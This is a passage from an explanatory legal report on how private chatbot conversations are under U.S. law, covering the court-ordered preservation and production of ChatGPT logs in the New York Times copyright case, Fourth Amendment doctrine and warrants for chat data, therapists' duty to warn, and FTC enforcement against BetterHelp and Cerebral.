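In an update on 22 October, OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September 2025. The range probably begins before the order because chats deleted in late April were still within the 30-day deletion period on 13 May. OpenAI stores the data separately, lets only a small legal and security team open it, and uses it only to meet legal obligations. It also said it would not turn the data over to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time".

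*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan of the law firm Duane Morris, advises AI developers to expect similar orders in future litigation. It recommends building systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A company with such a system would have a better chance of persuading a judge to let deletion continue for everyone else.

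### The concern for survivors of sexual assault

While the order was in force, Lubbe and Epstein (2025) warned in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* that it was especially dangerous for survivors of sexual assault. Some survivors cannot afford a therapist or are not ready to tell anyone they know, so they describe the assault to a chatbot first and may ask whether it counts as assault. Lubbe and Epstein imagine a lawyer later using that question in court to suggest that if the survivor was unsure, nobody else can be sure either. A first account of trauma is also often fragmentary, and a lawyer can present the gaps as inconsistencies. Lubbe and Epstein fear that survivors who learn their conversations are being kept will stop confiding in chatbots and have nowhere else to turn.

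The order probably exposed survivors less than the article suggests. It ended seven weeks after the article appeared and gave lawyers in other cases no access to the data. A lawyer who wants a survivor's chats can more easily demand the ones still in the survivor's account. A survivor who sues over emotional harm can also lose the privilege that protects therapy notes, as the plaintiff in *Brown v. Trovato* did, which weakens the contrast Lubbe and Epstein draw between those notes and the chats.

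Still, because of the order, survivors could no longer protect themselves by deleting a conversation before any case was expected. OpenAI committed to using the stored copies only for "legal obligations", which could also include a warrant or an order from another court.

### The dispute over 20 million logs

The news organisations also wanted to read conversations, and in May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion. In July they asked Wang to order OpenAI to produce 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had to retrieve the logs from offline storage, and it estimated that preparing 20 million would take about 12 weeks and preparing 120 million about 36. The news organisations accepted the smaller number but reserved the right to ask for more. The sample came from the conversations OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business, not the deleted ones it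 had set aside under the preservation order.

In October the two sides disagreed over how much of the sample OpenAI would hand over. OpenAI wanted to search it and produce only the conversations related to the news organisations' work. The news organisations estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the total, or roughly 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations. They demanded the whole sample and accused OpenAI of breaking an agreement to produce it. OpenAI denied that it had agreed to do so.

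Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. In her order of 7 November, she said the company had not explained why existing protections, including a protective order, were inadequate, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). She also cited a California case in which Anthropic had to produce five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the judge there had not had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for whole conversations.

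Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang refused in early December to reconsider. She held that conversations with no connection to journalism were relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defence, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Part of that defence is that people mostly use ChatGPT for things other than reading news articles. A conversation about panic attacks could therefore be relevant to a newspaper's lawsuit as evidence of those other uses. Wang soon ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors suing it.

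### Judge Stein's ruling on users' privacy

OpenAI (2025) appealed to Stein, calling the production one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal trial court had ever ordered. It relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which the federal appeals court for New York overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations. The trial judge in that case had not limited disclosure to relevant calls, even though the recordings involved hundreds of innocent people.

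OpenAI also cited *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), which concerned chats on a weight-loss app. Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker, who later decided *Brown*, refused to order Noom to produce every chat because users had written about their food anxieties and stress in their lives. She ordered a search for relevant terms instead. Wang thought *Noom* was different because all of the ChatGPT logs were relevant to fair use.

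Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, finding them neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law, the only grounds on which he could overturn them. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He pointed to the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. He also rejected the argument that Wang had to choose the least burdensome method of discovery, as the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider explains.

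Stein distinguished *Rajaratnam* because the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI (quoted in Lee). The distinction is fair, since OpenAI lawfully held the conversations and its users knew they were sending messages to a company's product. But patients also speak voluntarily to therapists, and people can ask a chatbot for help without expecting a newspaper's lawyers and experts to read the exchange.

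The users had no opportunity to make that argument themselves. OpenAI made it for them, although it also had its own reasons to limit the evidence. Because Stein reviewed Wang's decision deferentially, another judge could still require a keyword search in a different case, as Parker did.

### What de-identification removes

De-identification means removing the details that link a record to a person. OpenAI used its own software to strip names, contact information and numeric identifiers from the logs. In its brief to Stein, the company warned that the process was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as medical details. OpenAI's web page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes the same process more reassuringly, as intended to remove or mask personally identifiable information "and other private information". OpenAI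 had an incentive to stress the software's limits in court and its strengths to customers.

A detailed account of trauma is hard to anonymise. Suppose a nurse tells ChatGPT that a surgeon assaulted her after a leaving party at the only hospital in a ski town, that she reported him in March and that he now works in another state. Software can delete both names and the hospital's phone number, but her former colleagues would still recognise the story. Removing the town, jobs and dates too would protect her better, but would delete much of what she wrote. A long conversation increases the risk because each new detail reduces the number of people who could have written it.

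OpenAI's brief gives a well-known example of re-identification. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. AOL put its data on the open internet, whereas under the order in the copyright litigation only a limited group can read the logs, with controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. That group is much less likely than the public to recognise the nurse, but her account is still private even if the reader is a stranger.

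HIPAA also allows organisations to de-identify health records. One method requires them to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including exact dates and most locations smaller than a state, and to have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. HIPAA did not cover the consumer chats in OpenAI's sample, so OpenAI did not have to meet that standard.

### What happened after the ruling

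OpenAI made the 20 million logs available as ordered, a sample Stein had approved partly because it was small. On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more, from before it introduced a filter to block copies of protected works, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) described these as "recently discovered" anonymous conversations and reported that the parties still had to discuss privacy safeguards.

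In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct during discovery (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and that deletions continued after the preservation order. They also accuse it of misleading the court about whether it could search its logs, citing an OpenAI employee's April testimony. If they are right about the searches, a narrower preservation order may have been possible from the start. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to tell the jury about the deletions.

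The news organisations also complain that OpenAI redacted the logs so heavily that they were "unusable". OpenAI had argued earlier that de-identification left too much private information in the logs. Both could be true, because software that deletes every name may remove a reporter's byline the news organisations need but leave in someone's account of an assault.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the New York Times of trying to invade users' privacy, according to *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the company filed its opposition on 14 August and denied violating the preservation order.

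### What deleting a chat does now

Since 26 September 2025, OpenAI has again followed its ordinary 30-day deletion schedule for most users' deleted and temporary chats, with the usual exceptions for legal and security reasons. Temporary chats were no safer than ordinary ones under the 2025 order, because the order covered everything OpenAI would otherwise have deleted.

For a conversation to be permanently erased, the user has to delete it before a legal duty to keep it arises, and the company has to finish erasing its own copy before a court intervenes. The longer a company normally keeps data, the more a court can order it to preserve. Anthropic's five-year retention period for users who allow training could leave a large store of old conversations. Zero data retention leaves nothing to preserve, but OpenAI offers it to business customers who use its API, not to people with personal ChatGPT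 accounts.

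## When do conversations reach the police?

Police can obtain a chatbot conversation by searching the user's phone or computer or by serving a search warrant on the AI company. The company may also report the user voluntarily. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant to search the phone unless its owner consents. It probably requires one for the company's copy too, although courts have not settled that. The amendment does not restrict a company that chooses on its own to call the police.

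In August 2026 The Washington Post searched public records and local news reports and found chatbot conversations cited in 12 civil and criminal cases over two years, according to Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts*. The true number is probably higher, because investigators and litigants do not present everything they collect. The count does not measure how often police read such conversations or how many concern mental health. It also includes private lawsuits, such as one in which lawyers for social media companies obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager who blamed the companies' platforms for his mental health problems.

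### Searching the user's phone

Police often find the conversations on the suspect's own device, so they don't need to contact the AI company, as TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) explains. In Missouri, a man suspected of damaging 17 cars let police search his phone, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT whether investigators could tell he was responsible. He later pleaded guilty to felony property damage. In Michigan, a defendant's lawyer volunteered the client's devices to show openness, according to Eleftheria Online's *Οι «εξομολογήσεις» μας στα chatbots δεν είναι τόσο ιδιωτικές όσο νομίζουμε*, a Greek account of the Post's review.

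Neither search required a warrant, because consent is an exception to the warrant requirement. Without consent, police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even one they have just taken from someone under arrest. The Supreme Court held this in *Riley v. California* (2014), reasoning that a modern phone can reveal "the privacies of life".

A judge who issues a warrant can limit it to certain dates or kinds of data. A suspect who consents to a search can also set limits, but people who hand over a phone and its passcode rarely do. An officer looking for messages about smashed windscreens may then scroll through months of messages about depression.

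### The third-party doctrine

It is harder to say whether the Fourth Amendment protects the AI company's copy of a conversation. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records of his account. Three years later it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Under this third-party doctrine, someone who reveals information to a business takes the risk that the business will pass it to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) points out that a broad reading of the doctrine would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected.

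*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had used a court order, which required less than probable cause, to get 127 days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search and generally required a warrant. The records revealed where he had been, and therefore much about his family, religion and politics. He had not really chosen to share them, because phones generate the records automatically and people can hardly take part in modern life without one. The Court described its decision as narrow and kept the doctrine for other records.

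On 29 June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to search its users' location records for devices near the scene. The first step produced records for 19 devices. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining even a short stretch of this data is a search. The government argued that users had chosen to let Google record their movements. Justice Elena Kagan replied that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

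Kagan wrote for five justices, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the records as the user's digital property. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court.

### Would the Fourth Amendment protect a chat log?

Part of the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *Chatrie* fits chatbots well, although the decision does not mention AI. The Court compared Google's location records to a personal journal, and to emails, documents and photographs that users regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chatbot conversation about a failing marriage resembles a journal more than location records do. The digital-rights group EFF also compares chat threads to a handwritten diary and argues that police need a warrant to read them.

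Location data is still different from the content of a message, so *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) advises defence lawyers to rely on *United States v. Warshak* (2010) as well. In that case, a federal appeals court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a commercial provider and that the government needs a warrant to obtain them. The court found the Stored Communications Act unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed the government to get the emails without one.

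The government's best reply is that a chatbot user is writing to the AI company's own system, whereas an email provider carries a message to someone else. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from the defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, reads the decision as depending on how sensitive the data is, including whether users see it as theirs, and on whether they meant to share it in the ordinary sense of wanting a third party "to see or use it". Chatbot users do want the company's software to use their words, because it could not answer otherwise. But wanting software to process a message is different from wanting employees to read it, a distinction NACDL draws.

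The companies' terms are a more serious obstacle to Fourth Amendment protection. *Warshak* left open whether a provider could defeat its customers' expectation of privacy by telling them it would inspect their emails. OpenAI tells users that it monitors content for misuse and that staff and contractors may read some of it. In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff relied on similar terms when he found that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not confidential, though he was deciding privilege, not Fourth Amendment protection. But if such terms were enough to remove that protection, much of what people store online would lose it too.

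Lawyers on a panel that Perkins Coie summarised before *Chatrie* argued that chatbots are becoming indispensable, as the Supreme Court said phones were in *Carpenter*. The argument is weaker for chatbots for now, since only about half of American adults use them. The panel also warned that a user who connects outside plug-ins to a chatbot lets more companies see the data and may have a weaker privacy claim.

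A court that reads *Warshak* and *Chatrie* together seems more likely than not to require a warrant for the content of chats. State courts have split on search queries, the nearest comparison. Colorado's highest court found a privacy interest in a person's Google searches under the state constitution, but Pennsylvania's disagreed.

Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI discloses the content of conversations to American police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies (OpenAI, 2026). A subpoena is enough for other information, such as the name on the account. But a company can change its policy. A constitutional rule requiring a warrant would bind the police regardless of the policy, and it would let a defendant ask the judge to exclude conversations obtained illegally. The Stored Communications Act, even if it covers chatbots, does not provide for exclusion.

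A warrant requirement is also much weaker than a privilege. Suppose the parent in the custody dispute, who told a chatbot about drinking heavily, causes a crash with the child in the car. With probable cause, police could get a warrant for the relevant messages, however private they are. Privilege might keep the therapist's notes out of the criminal case, although many states make exceptions for child abuse or neglect.

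### The first known warrant for ChatGPT data

In September 2025, federal agents obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to hand over ChatGPT user data. Forbes later described it as the first known federal warrant for such data. Homeland Security Investigations was looking for the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had pasted some of the exchanges into their chat. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. Another, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, produced a comic poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

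Neither exchange had anything to do with the crime. The agents used the wording of the prompts and replies to find the account they came from. The warrant required OpenAI to hand over the user's name, login details, internet addresses, session histories and details of other conversations. The company supplied a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. Agents also built a profile of the suspect from personal details he had let slip to the undercover agent, such as his work on a military base.

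Pfefferkorn argues in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that this warrant was properly limited, because a specific prompt and two distinctive replies were very unlikely to match the wrong person. She worries about broader "reverse" warrants, in which police demand the identity of everyone who typed certain words. Police have already served such warrants on Google for search terms. A demand for the names of everyone who searched for the address of a burned house might identify the arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza driver.

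Reverse warrants could be especially intrusive for people who confide in chatbots. For example, if the police suspected that a fatal overdose was murder, they might ask OpenAI to identify every user in the county who had asked how much of a particular sedative is lethal. The results might include the killer, but would probably also include people who had been thinking about suicide and had told nobody else.

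Courts disagree about whether reverse warrants are lawful. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers Texas held that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. *Chatrie* left the issue open. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account "unambiguously", which seems to exclude a broad search by topic. But Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply that rule to a warrant that matches many users.

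### United States v. Kim

In *United States v. Kim*, federal prosecutors in Manhattan obtained a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man they had already charged. Richard Kim, the former chief executive of a company called Zero Edge, was accused of defrauding investors. On 15 June 2026, his lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield to quash the warrant, arguing that it was too broad, that its dates were wrong, and that the records would reveal his privileged communications with his lawyers and the lawyers' work product. Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*).

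Kim said he had used AI for research on his case. The prosecutors replied that a chatbot is not a lawyer and that its users cannot reasonably expect confidentiality. Later that month Schofield refused to quash the warrant. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, she did not decide whether the records were privileged, and Kim could still claim privilege over specific items.

That approach gives a defendant some protection for legal research but little for personal conversations. Kim's lawyers had also told the court that gambling disorder would be an issue in the defence. Work-product protection would not normally cover a defendant's messages about his gambling unless he wrote them to prepare his case.

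### How often governments ask

Every six months, OpenAI publishes the number of requests for user data it receives from governments. Content requests are for prompts, replies and files. Non-content requests are for information such as names, email addresses and payment details. In an emergency request, police ask for data without the usual legal process because they believe someone is in danger.

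| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Content and non-content requests each rose about elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, but for only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received two content requests in the same six months, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both.

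The product has hundreds of millions of users, so any one person's chance of appearing in these numbers is very small. The numbers exclude phone searches, reports that OpenAI makes unprompted, and national-security demands. The law allows companies to report national-security demands only in broad ranges, and OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025.

Federal law also lets police ask OpenAI, without a judge's approval, to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. If the user later deletes a preserved conversation, police can still obtain OpenAI's copy. OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data to a government, unless the law forbids this or notice could endanger someone. A user who receives no notice cannot challenge the warrant in advance the way Kim did.

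### A therapist's duty to protect others

Therapists sometimes have to break confidentiality even when the police haven't asked them for anything. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university clinic, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her in October 1969. California's highest court held that when a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. That may mean warning the victim or telling the police, but other steps can be enough.

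States have since adopted different rules. Under California's statute, a therapist can now be liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. In Florida, psychologists must tell the police about a specific threat if they judge that the patient is able to carry it out and intends to do so imminently. Texas allows but does not require therapists to tell the police or medical staff, and in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999) its highest court refused to create a duty to warn.

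A therapist's warning to the authorities doesn't necessarily end the patient's privilege. In *United States v. Chase* (2003), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a psychiatrist who had reported a patient's threats still could not testify about them at the patient's trial. Other courts have disagreed. A chatbot user whose messages reach the police has no privilege to claim.

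### When OpenAI reports a user

OpenAI uses software to detect conversations that may involve dangerous behaviour and has staff review them. If the reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company may contact the police. TechSpot reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it does so.

In a case in Palm Beach County, Florida, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a ChatGPT user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The FBI alerted local police, who traced the woman and, according to TechSpot, learned that the user, Darren Zhou, had been messaging her anonymously after the breakup. Police arrested him in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty in August to stalking and making electronic threats. The judge sentenced him to eight years of probation. A Florida therapist who heard the same plans might well have had to call the police too.

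According to Eleftheria Online, OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge killer's account for breaking its rules but did not alert the police, and Sam Altman later apologised for that. Whether the law requires an AI company to warn anyone is now in dispute. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

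The duty to warn in *Tarasoff* was based on the special relationship between a therapist and a patient. A therapist can ask what a patient meant, assess the risk over several sessions and arrange hospital care, whereas a reviewer at an AI company sees only text from a stranger. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have distressing, unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love. A trained therapist would usually recognise these thoughts as a symptom, but a reviewer might mistake them for a plan and send the police to the person's home. A legal duty to warn would probably lead to more mistaken reports, because a company would face liability for missing a threat but much less risk for reporting a harmless user.

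If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it limits what a chatbot company may report. Under the Act's emergency exception, a service may, but need not, disclose the contents of communications to the government if the service believes in good faith that "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's standard refers only to "harm", which could include less serious injuries, so a report could meet that standard without qualifying for the exception.

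Police can generally read messages that the company's staff have already read and reported to them. To read the rest of the account, they would normally get a warrant, and the reported messages may provide the probable cause.

### When the danger is to the user

OpenAI's software also looks for signs of self-harm, but the company's published standard for contacting the police covers only harm to others. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The following month, however, Altman said that if a user under 18 was thinking about suicide, the company would try to contact the user's parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

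The law would allow OpenAI to do more for adults, since the emergency exception covers danger to "any person", including the user. The company's policy on government requests uses similar language. If relatives ask the police to find someone who has disappeared after writing about suicide, the police can make an emergency request for that person's data.

Therapists also treat suicide differently from threats to others. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court held that *Tarasoff* did not require a psychiatrist to warn a patient's parents about the risk of suicide. But therapists must take reasonable care of a suicidal patient, which can mean more frequent sessions, a safety plan or, in the most serious cases, involuntary hospital treatment. They can usually break confidentiality if necessary to keep the patient alive.

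An AI company's chatbot can suggest a crisis line, but if the user ignores the suggestion, the company may have to choose between doing nothing and sending police to someone in distress. The police may save the person's life, but their visit can also frighten the person or end in violence. Users who expect the police to come may also stop telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

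## What has the FTC done about mental-health apps?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has acted against several online mental-health services that gave users' data to advertisers. It could do so whether or not HIPAA applied to them. Those services used human therapists or prescribers. The FTC has so far mostly gathered information about chatbots, although in September 2026 it confirmed a broad investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

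### Deceptive and unfair practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company can deceive by omitting information as well as by lying. For example, if a privacy policy lists a company's reasons for sharing data but leaves out advertising, readers may conclude that the company does not share data with advertisers.

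A practice can be unfair under Section 5 even if the company made no promise about it. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. An AI company that promised nothing about privacy could therefore violate Section 5 by secretly selling users' descriptions of their suicidal thoughts to a data broker.

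A user can complain to the FTC but cannot sue under Section 5. Most companies that the FTC accuses settle by accepting a consent order, which sets rules for their future conduct. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates the order. In March 2023 the FTC said the maximum penalty was $50,120 per violation.

### When sharing data counts as a breach

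The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) applies to vendors of "personal health records", and some related companies, that HIPAA does not cover. After a breach of unsecured health data that identifies people, they must tell the people affected, the FTC and sometimes the news media. The rule dates from 2009, but the FTC did not enforce it until 2023, according to Jones Day's *FTC Issues Final Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024). An amended version, which explicitly covers health apps, took effect on 29 July 2024.

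Under the amended rule, a breach can be a hack or a company's own decision to share or sell identifiable health information without the user's authorisation, as Faegre Drinker's *FTC Updates Health Breach Notification Rule* explains. This includes sending the information to advertising networks or to platforms such as Facebook and Google for targeted advertising, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *FTC Revised Health Breach Notification Rule Goes into Effect*.

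Suppose a mood-tracking app imports sleep data from a user's watch and sends an advertising network a list of everyone who has logged symptoms of depression. If the users did not authorise the disclosure, it is a reportable breach under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, even though nobody hacked the app. The developer must notify the users without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. A company that violates the rule faces civil penalties, according to the New York State Dental Association's *FTC Issues Updated Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024). The FTC can therefore seek a fine for a first offence, which Section 5 alone does not normally allow.

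The FTC brought its first case under the Health Breach Notification Rule in February 2023 against GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts and telehealth. It alleged that GoodRx had shared users' health information with advertising companies without their authorization and failed to report this as a breach. In 2024, the FTC amended the rule to state that a breach includes unauthorized disclosure by the company.

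Whether the rule covers a chatbot depends mainly on what counts as a personal health record. The old definition required a record that could draw on several sources. In a statement attached to the FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023), Commissioner Christine Wilson explained that BetterHelp's records did not qualify because the company got health information only from its customers. Under the amended definition, coverage depends on whether a product has the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources, even if a user never turns that feature on.

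ChatGPT's health feature, which can connect to hospital records and Apple Health, seems to fit the new definition, but an emotional-support app that stores only what its users type may not. A general chatbot that can read a user's calendar and email is harder to classify. It can draw on several sources, but a company could argue that its chat history doesn't become a health record when some users discuss their health.

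### What BetterHelp promised

BetterHelp is an online service that matches customers with licensed therapists, who treat them by video, phone, live chat or text message. It also ran versions such as Faithful Counseling for Christians, Pride Counseling for LGBTQ people and Teen Counseling. New visitors filled in a questionnaire that asked whether they felt overwhelming sadness, took medication or had thought about hurting themselves.

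The FTC's complaint against BetterHelp, reprinted in Clym's *FTC Settles Charges For Use Of Sensitive Data For Advertising*, describes the company's privacy promises. From at least August 2017, BetterHelp told visitors who reached the medication question that "any information provided in this questionnaire will stay private between you and your counselor." It narrowed the promise to "this information" in December 2020 and to "your health information" in January 2021, then deleted it in October 2021. BetterHelp also told people who signed up for its Christian, LGBTQ and teenage versions that it would never share their email addresses with anyone.

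BetterHelp linked to its privacy policy in small, faint type at the bottom of the page. Until September 2019 the policy did not mention using this information for advertising, and until September 2020 it did not mention disclosing it for that purpose. Even then, it did not tell customers that the advertising companies could use the data for their own purposes.

BetterHelp also displayed a HIPAA seal on every page from September 2013 to December 2020, next to seals from outside organisations. Its customer-service staff told people the company was "HIPAA certified", but no government agency or other outside body had checked its practices against HIPAA. Hundreds of its therapists were not subject to HIPAA, and BetterHelp did not know which ones. It removed the seal after the FTC sent it a formal demand for information.

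### How the data reached advertisers

According to the FTC, BetterHelp uploaded lists of its visitors' and customers' email addresses to Facebook. It first hashed each address, converting it into a string of letters and numbers. Hashing makes the addresses hard to recover from a stolen list, but the same address always produces the same string. Facebook could therefore hash the addresses it already had, look for matching strings, and link BetterHelp visitors to their Facebook accounts. BetterHelp had agreed to Facebook's standard terms, which described this matching. Facebook matched over 4 million of the more than 7 million addresses that BetterHelp uploaded in 2017 and 2018.

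BetterHelp also placed tracking code, often called pixels, on its web pages. When a visitor took certain steps, such as opening an account or giving a particular answer in the questionnaire, the code automatically sent Facebook a signal, along with an email or IP address to identify the visitor. BetterHelp disguised some of these signals with neutral labels, such as "AddToWishlist" for a visitor who had been in therapy before. But in July 2018 a junior marketing analyst explained to a Facebook employee what that label meant. BetterHelp had put the analyst, a recent graduate with no marketing experience, in charge of deciding which health information to upload to Facebook.

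The FTC listed these disclosures, among others:

| Recipient | Data | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Email addresses of over 7 million visitors and customers | 2017–2018 |
| Facebook | The fact that over 1.5 million people had been in therapy before | November 2018–March 2020 |
| Facebook | The fact that over 3.5 million people rated their finances "good" or "fair" | October 2018–November 2020 |
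| Snapchat | Email and internet addresses of about 5.6 million visitors | January 2019 |
| Criteo | Email addresses of over 70,000 visitors | July 2018–January 2019 |
| Pinterest | Visitors' email addresses (number not stated) | August 2019–September 2020 |

BetterHelp used the data to show more ads to people who had visited without signing up, and to find new customers who resembled existing ones. It also used the answers of about 600,000 people at Pride Counseling who had said their LGBTQ identity contributed to their mental-health concerns, so that Facebook could look for similar people.

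The FTC treated even an email address as health information, because BetterHelp collected addresses only from people seeking therapy. Most of what BetterHelp shared would look harmless on an ordinary shopping site, but it let Facebook learn that someone had looked for a counsellor without seeing their diagnosis.

After journalists reported on the data sharing in February 2020, customers complained. BetterHelp gave its customer-service staff a script that denied the sharing, and senior employees gave similar denials to health insurers and patient-advocacy companies that asked. BetterHelp cut back the practices in December 2020, when the FTC was already investigating.

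### The settlement and the refunds

The FTC charged BetterHelp with eight violations of Section 5. Six were for deception, including over the HIPAA seal. For the other two, which were for unfairness, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had not taken reasonable steps to protect people's data and had not obtained their express consent before collecting, using and disclosing it.

BetterHelp settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The company defended its advertising methods as standard in the industry but said it understood "the FTC's desire to set new precedents around consumer marketing", according to Axios' *FTC order bars BetterHelp from sharing data with social media platforms* (2023).

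The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 7 July 2023 forbids BetterHelp from sharing a person's health information with third parties for advertising, or sharing other personal information so that they can target that person. BetterHelp needs the customer's express consent for other disclosures to third parties, and a paragraph in its privacy policy does not count as consent. The company had to tell the advertising companies to delete what they had received, and it must have an outside assessor review its privacy programme every two years. The order lasts for at least 20 years.

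BetterHelp also paid $7.8 million, about 1% of its 2021 revenue. The FTC reasoned that customers would have paid less for counselling had they known about the data sharing. *FTC to Advertisers*, an analysis by the law firm Kelley Drye, points out that the settlement papers do not explain the legal basis for the payment. Wilson thought the payment came under Section 19 of the FTC Act, which lets the FTC seek refunds in court for conduct that a reasonable company would have known was dishonest or fraudulent.

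In May 2024 the FTC (2024) began notifying about 800,000 people who had paid for BetterHelp's services between August 2017 and December 2020 that they could claim refunds. The Associated Press (2024) reported that each payment would be just under $10. Because money was left over, the FTC's administrator sent about $2.6 million more to more than 534,000 people who had accepted the first payment. Someone who accepted both payments received about $15 on average, less than the price of two days' subscription at $60 to $90 a week.

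### What Cerebral added

Cerebral, a telehealth company that offered treatment for mental illness and addiction, agreed to a settlement in April 2024. Like BetterHelp, it had allegedly shared patients' data with advertising companies despite its privacy promises. The recipients included TikTok, LinkedIn and Snapchat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cerebral Telehealth to Pay $7 Million Fine Over Patient Privacy* (2024). Cerebral had also mailed postcards without envelopes to 6,000 patients, so anyone who handled the mail could link those patients to medical diagnoses.

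The restrictions on Cerebral's advertising go further than those on BetterHelp's. Cerebral may not use health information for most advertising, even if it keeps the data to itself, whereas BetterHelp's order stops it from disclosing health information to others for advertising. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, called Cerebral's ban the first of its kind, according to HealthITSecurity.

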